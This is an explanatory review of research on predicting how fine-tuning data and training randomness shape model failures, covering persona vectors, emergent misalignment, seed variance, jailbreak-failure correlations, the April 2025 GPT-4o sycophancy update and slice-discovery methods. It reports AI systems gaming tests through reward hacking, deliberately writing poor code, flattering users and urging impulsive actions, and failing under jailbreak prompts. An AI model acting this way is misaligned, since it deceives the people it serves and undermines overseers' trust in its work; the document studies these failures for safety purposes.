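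On the multiple-choice questions, all four models picked up less misbehaviour from the cleaned data than from the full data, but for three of them the difference was at most about a quarter of a percentage point. GPT-4.1 did better when the researchers deleted 244 conversations at random than when they made the targeted deletions.

They also audited the model's behaviour with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, in which one model holds long conversations with the model under test and a judge model rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on the cleaned set. With 1,500 conversations per version, the 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned versions was indistinguishable from zero, so it is unclear whether the cleaning changed how the model behaves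 in conversation.

There may have been little to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with flattering business advice, cleaning reduced the added misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions by 26% in one model and 59% in another. A developer who suspects a particular contamination has more reason to use the method than one cleaning ordinary data.

The filter also missed most of the answers in which an assistant deliberately did poor work on a coding task. In a mixture of harmless and flawed examples, a language model found 2% of these answers without the forecasts and 21% with them. Deliberately weak code is hard for both people and models to distinguish from an honest attempt.

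The evidence is limited to fine-tuning on 1,000 example answers. Nobody has tested these forecasts on developers' post-training data, which are often hundreds of times larger and include preference pairs and rewards.

### Why the model matters as well as the data

The same fine-tuning data can affect two models differently because of what each learned earlier. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) first trained a model in a way that linked two behaviours without making it show either. When the model was then trained on one of them, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal, it also showed the other. A model that had not had the earlier training learned only the behaviour in the data.

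An evaluator cannot find the difference between these two models by reading the owl examples, but can look for it in the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Bhalla and colleagues used activations to see what preference data reward, and researchers have also used them to forecast how fine-tuning on example answers will affect a model.

### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or a wish to harm people. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one:

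1. Write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model write answers under each prompt.
3. Use a judge model to keep only coherent answers that clearly show, or clearly lack, the trait.
4. Average the model's activations over each set of answers, at one layer of the network, and subtract:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

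Adding a multiple of a trait's persona vector $v$ to the activations while the model writes makes the model show more of that trait. Researchers also use persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning and filter training data. To screen a dataset, an evaluator can run its answers through the model and measure how far the activations lie along $v$. If the dataset's answers produce activations further along the flattery vector than the model's own answers do, training on the dataset should make the model more flattering.

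This would not work if fine-tuning created the trait from nothing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors in OLMo-3 7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still changed the finished chatbot's behaviour, although they pointed in a noticeably different direction from later ones. The vector for harming people reached full strength early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end.

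There is also some evidence that emergent misalignment uses directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad data made it misbehave in up to 45.4% of answers.

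The main weakness of persona vectors as a forecasting tool is that someone must first name the trait. An evaluator with vectors only for malice and flattery would not foresee a model developing a love of owls.

### Simulating the effect of training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that does not need a vector for each trait. They call it *Manipulating Data Features*. The untrained model reads every training example, and the evaluator records its activations at the last token of each one. At layer $l$, the average over $n$ examples is

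$$h_f^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

The evaluator then asks the untrained model a test question, such as which animal it likes best, and adds a multiple of this average to its activations $a^{(l)}$ while it answers:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \lambda\, h_f^{(l)}$$

The forecast is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. The idea is that training would push the model towards whatever the examples have in common, and that adding the average imitates that push. The evaluator still has to choose the test questions.

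*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives a reason to think that fine-tuning data could be used to forecast misbehaviour. According to the paper, telling a teacher model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations, and a student model trained on numbers the teacher generates learns a similar vector.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on data meant to give a model hidden preferences. People and language models had screened these data for any mention of the preferred thing. The table gives the share of answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, that named each of them:

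| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but did not indicate that he would appear in nearly every answer. The New York forecast was wrong altogether. Training on ordinary data also made the model almost stop naming New York, so the hidden preference probably wasn't the cause, but the method didn't predict that effect either.

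The researchers also tried values of the multiplier $\lambda$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer making a real forecast wouldn't know in advance which value is best, because that depends on the model and the task. Too large a value makes the model write nonsense.

In a related test on unsafe answers, the published results for different multipliers show that "best" meant the highest forecast. A multiplier of 1 gave a forecast of 43.25% and a multiplier of 2 gave 47.25%. The true figure after training was 41.85%, but the researchers reported 47.25%. A multiplier of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so always choosing the highest result can never forecast a fall. If the researchers chose the New York figure in the same way, the method could not have got it right.

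The same test included the secure and insecure code from research on emergent misalignment. Before training, 40.75% of the model's answers to attack prompts were unsafe. The figure rose to 45.40% after training on insecure code (44.85% was forecast) and to 47.85% after training on secure code (45.05% was forecast). The forecasts were fairly accurate, but insecure code did not raise the figure more than secure code did, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can predict emergent misalignment where it does occur.

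The method's advantage is that it needs little computation. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds of computing time on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 seconds for training. Four of the 8,747 Reagan examples were enough to forecast a rise. However, every example in these tests carried the hidden preference, and a real dataset would probably contain some that didn't. Outsiders can't use the method on closed models such as GPT-4.1, because they have no access to the activations.

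### From one subject to another

A developer who finds that a model gives unsafe medical advice also needs to know whether it gives unsafe advice on other subjects, such as home repairs. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the rate of unsafe advice in one subject often predicts the rate in another.

The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, or on flattering answers about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate over a very wide range, so that some models hardly learned the behaviour and others showed it almost all the time. A judge model then measured how often each model showed the behaviour in the training subject (*in-domain*) and in subjects outside the training data (*out-of-domain*).

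Plotted against each other, the raw rates do not lie on a straight line, since neither can go below 0% or above 100%. The researchers therefore converted each rate with the *probit* function, written $\Phi^{-1}$. It gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. After this conversion, the rates follow

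$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The intercept $a$ and slope $b$ depend on the two subjects but are roughly the same across models and training settings. For medical and do-it-yourself (DIY) advice, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers judged the answers. The table below uses a slope of 0.6 and, for illustration, an assumed intercept of −0.5.

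| Unsafe medical answers | Probit | −0.5 + 0.6 × probit | Forecast for unsafe DIY answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |

An evaluator who measures 84% on medical questions would forecast 54% on DIY questions without asking the model any of them. Someone still has to train the model before the evaluator can measure the in-domain rate, and the evaluator needs results from earlier models to work out the line for that pair of subjects.

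In 2021, Miller and colleagues found a similar relation in classifiers. For many kinds of model, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on a different kind of data, again along a straight line after the probit conversion. They called this *accuracy on the line*. Mukherjee and colleagues extended it from accuracy to how often a model behaves in a certain way.

### How far to trust the line

A line can fit past results well and still fail on a new model. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore fitted each line to four of their models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the new model's average rate every time. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both, so the 54% forecast above would mean roughly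 44% to 64%.

For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 predictions scored below zero. The worst was the prediction of how OLMo-3 7B's unsafe advice about extreme sports would carry over to cooking. This model's rate in a new subject changed little with its rate in the training subject. Between extreme sports and medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. An evaluator with a model from an unfamiliar family should measure a few out-of-domain rates before relying on the line.

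The choice of judge affects the rate of unsafe answers far more than the slope of the line. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY, 25.4% were unsafe by the researchers' own criteria and 4.3% by the stricter definition from Betley and colleagues. Under both definitions, the points lay close to a line with a similar slope. An evaluator can therefore use whichever definition suits the product, as long as they use the same one for the earlier models and the new one.

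Most changes to training move a model along the line without shifting the line itself. LoRA and penalties on large parameters reduced unsafe advice in new subjects mainly because the model learned less in the training subject. The exception was the choice of which layers to train. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They also compared pairs of these models that gave unsafe answers equally often in the training subject, and at least half the time. In new subjects, the median rate of unsafe answers was 28 percentage points lower for the models trained only in the last three layers. A line fitted to models trained in all layers would overestimate the spread in a model trained only in its last layers.

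Whichever layers the researchers trained, models flattered about as often in new subjects as in the subject where they had learned to flatter. An evaluator who finds flattery on legal questions can therefore expect a similar rate on financial ones.

### From one value to another

The effects of training can also spread from one behaviour to another, even when the trained behaviour is desirable. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four open models to follow 49 of these values, one value at a time, and tested each resulting model on all 66.

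The tests put the model in situations where two values recommend different actions. If a model acts on a value in a share $q$ of these situations before training and $q'$ after it, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{q'-q}{1-q} & \text{if } q' \ge q\\[2ex] \dfrac{q'-q}{q} & \text{if } q' < q\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model acts considerately towards third parties in 60% of situations. If training it to be honest raises this rate to 80%, $G$ is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the gap to 100%. If the rate instead falls to 30%, $G$ is −0.5, because the rate has halved.

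The researchers then tried to predict $G$ from how similar two values are. Comparing the written descriptions of the values hardly helped, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's activations as it wrote answers for and against each value, much as in a persona vector, did far better, with the best methods reaching 0.45. No similarity score could have achieved a correlation above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training for honesty may affect consideration more than training for consideration affects honesty.

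A predictor with a correlation of 0.45 is useful for choosing which side effects to test first, but it will miss many of them. The correlation of 0.05 matters to anyone who reviews a model's intended values on paper, because two values that sound alike may have little influence on each other in training.

The same comparison helped predict how firmly a model holds to its values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 random sets of six values each. They then inserted a reply that violated the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values or kept violating them. Models trained on sets with more similar activations were more likely to return to their values, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions had no significant correlation with whether models did so. Before training, a developer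 could use the activation comparison to find the sets of values that a model is most likely to abandon under pressure, then test those most thoroughly.

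## When the training data do not settle where the errors will fall

Most of the forecasts so far assume that two models trained on the same data will have the same weak points. Researchers can test this by training a model several times and changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random parts of training, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples.

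### Equal scores, different failures

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model on MultiNLI 100 times. The 100 resulting models had similar accuracy on ordinary test questions, between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences that share their words but in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second. A model that relies on word overlap gets these wrong, and guessing would score 50%.

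| First sentence | Does it imply this? (No) | Worst model | Best model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 0% | 5% | 2% |

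Someone who had noticed the overlap shortcut in the training data could have named all four slices in advance. The forecast would have held for every model on the last two slices. On the first two, it would have been right on average but of little use for any particular model, whose error rate could range from about 25% or 35%, depending on the slice, to nearly 100%.

All 100 models also got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test questions wrong, about a third of the errors a single model makes. Some of those questions arguably have wrong labels, and others require counting or everyday knowledge, such as the length of a forearm.

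### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for this mixture. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data.

Some spurious features improve ordinary test scores, while others make no difference to them. Relying on chest drains to spot collapsed lungs improves scores, because a drain can reflect information that the rest of the image doesn't contain, so training favors this shortcut in every model. When a model can score just as well without a shortcut, the random seed can determine whether it uses one. Examining the training data is therefore much more useful for predicting errors from the first kind of feature than from the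 second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to see how much changing the seed can affect a model. The copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly helped predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

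The medical results are less clear-cut. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition model also differed in how evenly they performed across skin types, so a hospital could have judged one copy fairer than another. But the differences between copies were clearly larger than chance alone would produce for only one of the four skin types the researchers examined.

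### Tests on newer language models

These models are old, and fine-tuned classifiers may be a special case. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small text-generating models, ten at each of five sizes. Models of the same size had similar accuracy in all but two runs, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

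Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, report the most direct test on models with safety training. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets and gave each model the same post-training under two seeds, producing 150 models with a billion parameters each. For each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training, they measured how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

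| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

Knowing that two models had the same pretraining data therefore does very little to help predict which prompts they both fail on. Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, because small differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation are enough to change the course of training.

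The data matter more for *how often* a model fails. They accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed, though all three figures have large uncertainty. The correlation of 0.779 is also high. Nearly all the models refused the plainest harmful requests and failed on the most effective prompts. A broad forecast can still hold after a new training run even when the ranking of individual prompts changes.

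### Does fine-tuning reliably cause misbehaviour?

The seed can also affect whether emergent misalignment appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Two models showed significant misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one seed.

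The yes-or-no count exaggerates the disagreement. On a ten-point scale, insecure code lowered the alignment score of Llama 3.1 70B by 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant). All five models moved in the same direction both times. In such cases, forecasters who have to say whether a misbehaviour will "appear", as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, are partly predicting whether a noisy score will cross a threshold.

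The length of training also matters. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task but showed no significant misalignment. By the end of training, it was the most misaligned of the 12 models. The training examples don't show when the developer will stop training.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found that the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Fine-tuning made models more harmful with all five seeds, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives another reason not to overstate the role of luck. Its experiments varied how the learning rate changed during training to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples.

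Details that an evaluator might ignore can matter more than the seed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped significantly when advice examples were rewritten as coding examples, or coding examples as advice, with the content unchanged.

### Harmless data can strengthen harmful data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding good examples to a dataset with some bad ones strengthened the effect of the bad ones, although we would expect the good examples to dilute it.

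The main experiment is a variant of subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer in German continued 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael, and its answers contained only numbers. A student trained on these alone never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added to the training data 100,000 sequences that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

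More training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the original 5,000 examples for the same number of steps produced no German. Replacing the added number sequences with general instructions removed the effect.

The likely reason is the familiar problem of two features that always occur together. In the first dataset, every example has both the number task and the name Michael. The student connects German with the task, which doesn't come up in conversation. The added examples contain the same task without German, so the student has to connect German with the name instead. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in conversations mentioning the name is

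$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of suspect examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean task resembles the suspect one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and $n_p = 5{,}000$, the formula gives 3% without clean data, 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$), and still 3% with any number of unrelated clean examples ($q = 0$). The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the direction of the effect matters more than the match with the experiment.

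The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of *reward hacking*, where a model games the stated test instead of doing the task. The examples included a standing instruction to reward hack, a technique meant to keep the habit from spreading to normal use. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When 20% of the training examples were reward hacking and the rest were ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a standard test would have missed the change.

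The models were small, and the researchers built the datasets to show the effect. In other studies they cite, clean data weakened the harmful data or made no difference. But a developer can't establish that a suspicious dataset is safe by training a model on only that dataset, and a forecaster who scores each dataset separately would miss this kind of interaction. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

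The order of training stages can matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained simple agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and then another. When the two shapes shared a feature, reversing the order could significantly change which objects the agents later preferred. A model with only a few adjustable numbers still predicted those preferences well from the full sequence of training. At least in a maze, then, the combined effect of several training stages can be predictable even when it isn't the sum of their separate effects, if the forecaster knows how they interact.

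### Weird generalisation

Some effects are hard to foresee even with one small dataset. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named a bird species by a name not used since the 19th century. The model then behaved as if it were in that century. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38. In another experiment, training the model to name only Israeli dishes led it to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers call this *weird generalisation*.

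At least two rules fit the bird data perfectly: "use old names for birds" and "behave as if it is the 19th century". The researchers suggest that the second is easier for the model to adopt, because its pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers and none who are old-fashioned only about birds. They caution that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it, and they think a general predictive theory may be difficult to find.

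The random seed matters here as well. In one experiment, researchers trained models to play certain US presidents in response to codes containing the president's number, then tested them on presidents left out of the training data. Models trained with some seeds failed, while others rose rapidly from chance to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data. There was no corresponding change in the training loss, so a developer could not have detected the jump by watching it.

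### How well people foresee failures

People who use a language model also predict whether it will answer correctly, usually from a few of its earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such predictions across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised their estimate.

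A small language model could predict, with an AUROC of 0.81, when people would revise their expectations of a model. But these revisions often didn't match how the models performed. After seeing a correct answer to a puzzle about players swapping positions in a football match, people became more confident that Llama 2 70B would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong. They also became more confident in its basic arithmetic after it solved an economics problem, and it got the arithmetic wrong too.

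Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as estimated by the small model, matched each model's actual answers. GPT-4 ranked first for someone who uses a model when at least 50% sure it will answer correctly, but last for someone who requires 99%. The researchers take this as a sign that capable models give people false confidence.

That ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. At the 99% setting, a model's score is close to people's average doubt that it would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. So people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed, and the weakest model about 61%. For every model, people's expectations did little to distinguish the questions it would fail. These models are now old, and people may have since learned to predict failures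 better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers have far more information about a model than ordinary users do, but they still sometimes mispredict its errors. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

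The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

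Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. But the model did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

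The user trial was a poor check on this fault, because a model that has learned to earn approval will probably also do well in a trial that measures approval. Training on human feedback was already known to encourage agreement, so someone who knew about the new reward could have predicted that the model would become more sycophantic. They could not have predicted how much more from any one of the changes alone, so they would have needed to test the combined model for sycophancy.

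### Checking which predictions persist

An evaluator can find out which predicted weak points come from the data by training the model again:

1. Write down the predicted slices, and the error rate at which each prediction counts as correct.
2. Train several models that differ only in their seed.
3. Train a few more with small changes to the data. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest adding ordinary examples of the same task that lack the suspect feature. Changing the format while keeping the content is another useful variation.
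4. Measure every model's error rate on every slice, using the same test examples.
5. Compare the spread between models with the spread that chance would produce in a slice of that size.

Suppose the evaluator of the X-ray model predicts problems with portable machines and with images of children, and gets these error rates from five seeds:

| Slice | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
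| All X-rays | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Portable machine | 40% | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% |
| Children | 6% | 24% | 7% | 19% | 5% |

The first prediction persists, so the evaluator should look for the cause in the data and can expect the next version to have the same problem unless someone fixes it. The second describes only some of the models. The average error rate across the five runs is 12%, which is not close to the rate of any single run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found such a split in small models learning addition. Runs that differed only in their seed fell into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers and one that couldn't. Evaluators should therefore report every run and test the model they plan to release.

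Step 5 matters because results on small slices vary a lot by chance. With 200 X-rays of children and a true error rate of 12%, chance gives a standard deviation of about 2 points, far below the 9 points in the table. With 20 X-rays it would be about 7 points, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the models differ or the gap is due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) shows that a test set can exaggerate the differences between training runs. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test data was only 0.21. For the larger version, nearly all of the variation would remain with unlimited test data.

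Five runs can also miss a problem. If a weakness appears in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that none of the five will show it. With ten runs the chance is 3%.

For large language models, the main obstacle is cost. Developers can often afford to repeat fine-tuning, which was enough to reveal the differences between the BERT models. But in Chang and colleagues' experiments, models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, so repeating only the post-training would have made those weak points seem far more determined by the data than they were. Developers can rarely afford to repeat pretraining. A developer who trains a large model once should treat its fine-grained weak points as specific to that pretraining run, and test again after the next one even if the data haven't changed.

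## Grouping held-out errors into slices

Once a model exists, an evaluator can run it on labelled examples and look for what its errors have in common, instead of guessing its weak points from the training data. The examples have to be held out of training, because a model that fits its training set perfectly, like Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model, makes no errors on it to group.

If someone has recorded a property of each input, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, evaluators can find the weak slices by grouping the inputs by that property. Often nobody has recorded the relevant property, such as the presence of chest drains in the collapsed-lung X-rays. *Slice discovery* methods try to find weak slices without anyone naming them first.

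### How Domino works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method with three steps. Suppose a model that detects birds in photographs also reports birds in empty skies:

1. **Embed.** A separate model converts each held-out photograph into an embedding. For ordinary photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP places text in the same space, so a photograph of an empty sky lies close to the words "clear sky".
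2. **Group.** A mixture model, which assumes that the data come from a fixed number of groups, adjusts those groups until they fit the data best. Each group has a typical embedding, a typical right label and a typical answer from the bird detector. One group might be "sky, no bird, detector reported a bird".
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, so that the description doesn't just name the class. From a long list of phrases, it then picks the one that best matches what is left.

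In the grouping step, the mixture model maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ its right label, $\hat y_i$ the detector's answer and $S_j$ the $j$-th group. If $\gamma$ is 0, the labels and answers drop out and Domino groups photographs only by what they show, mixing skies that fooled the detector with skies that didn't. If $\gamma$ is very large, it gathers errors of the same type whether or not the photographs look alike.

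Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice on which the model did badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. The slices were rare in training, broke a correlation that held elsewhere, or had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's correct name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice.

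The best method of 2022 missed nearly two thirds of the slices the researchers knew were there. For photographs that broke a correlation, Domino's mixture model did worse than a much cruder method that grouped images only by correct label and model answer, for example putting all false alarms together. The cruder method probably did better because a model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its errors of a given type for the same reason.

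### Compact groups and named concepts

Clustering gives no direct control over how closely the members of a slice resemble one another. Yu and colleagues made this resemblance, which they call *manifold compactness*, part of what their method maximises. They link each held-out input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each input to maximise

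$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on input $i$, $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance matters. The inputs with the highest weights form the slice, and a cap on the total weight keeps it small.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the slice can hold three inputs. Three unrelated errors with a loss of 1 each score 3. Three inputs that are all neighbours of one another, two of which the model got wrong, score 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. The method therefore selects the similar inputs, even though the model got one of them right.

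Yu and colleagues compared the method with Domino on 886 public test cases from Domino's benchmark. The table shows how many of the ten inputs that each method placed most firmly in its slice belonged to the slice that the researchers were looking for:

| Type of slice | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a correlation | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare in training | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Many wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

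The method needs only a loss for each input, so it also works for tasks other than classification. In a set of driving scenes, it found photographs in which a model had trouble locating pedestrians, and all the ones the researchers sampled were taken at night. The model's detection score was 53.8% on this slice and 71.4% overall. Among X-rays of healthy patients, the method selected images taken from the side, on which accuracy was 63.3% instead of 91.0%.

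A person still has to work out why the model fails on such a group. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, get the explanation from the model itself, using a *concept bottleneck model*. This kind of network first predicts a list of concepts, such as a bird's size and the background, and then works out its answer only from those. CB-SLICE uses it in three steps:

1. Take the held-out inputs that the model got wrong. Change each predicted concept in turn, and keep the concepts that affect the answer most.
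2. Group the errors by how confident the model was in each of these concepts.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that most determine which inputs belong to it, and note whether the model predicted those concepts correctly.

In a task of adding two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found a group in which the model had misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2. In Waterbirds, it found landbirds that the model had classified as waterbirds after misclassifying them as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The background alone didn't explain these errors, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

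Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four datasets with known weak slices, again by checking the ten most typical inputs. With one way of training the concept model, 83% to 100% of these inputs belonged to the right slice for CB-SLICE, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. But CB-SLICE's concept lists included the properties that defined the slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. It would be worse at finding weaknesses that depend on properties missing from its list. To use it on an ordinary network, an evaluator would also have to train a concept bottleneck model first.

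### What people conclude from a slice

A discovered slice is only a set of inputs. To use it, someone has to describe what the inputs have in common, and that description has to hold for inputs outside the set. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions hold.

Researchers showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than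 on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Where the photographs came from | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Overall, about half of the descriptions were wrong.

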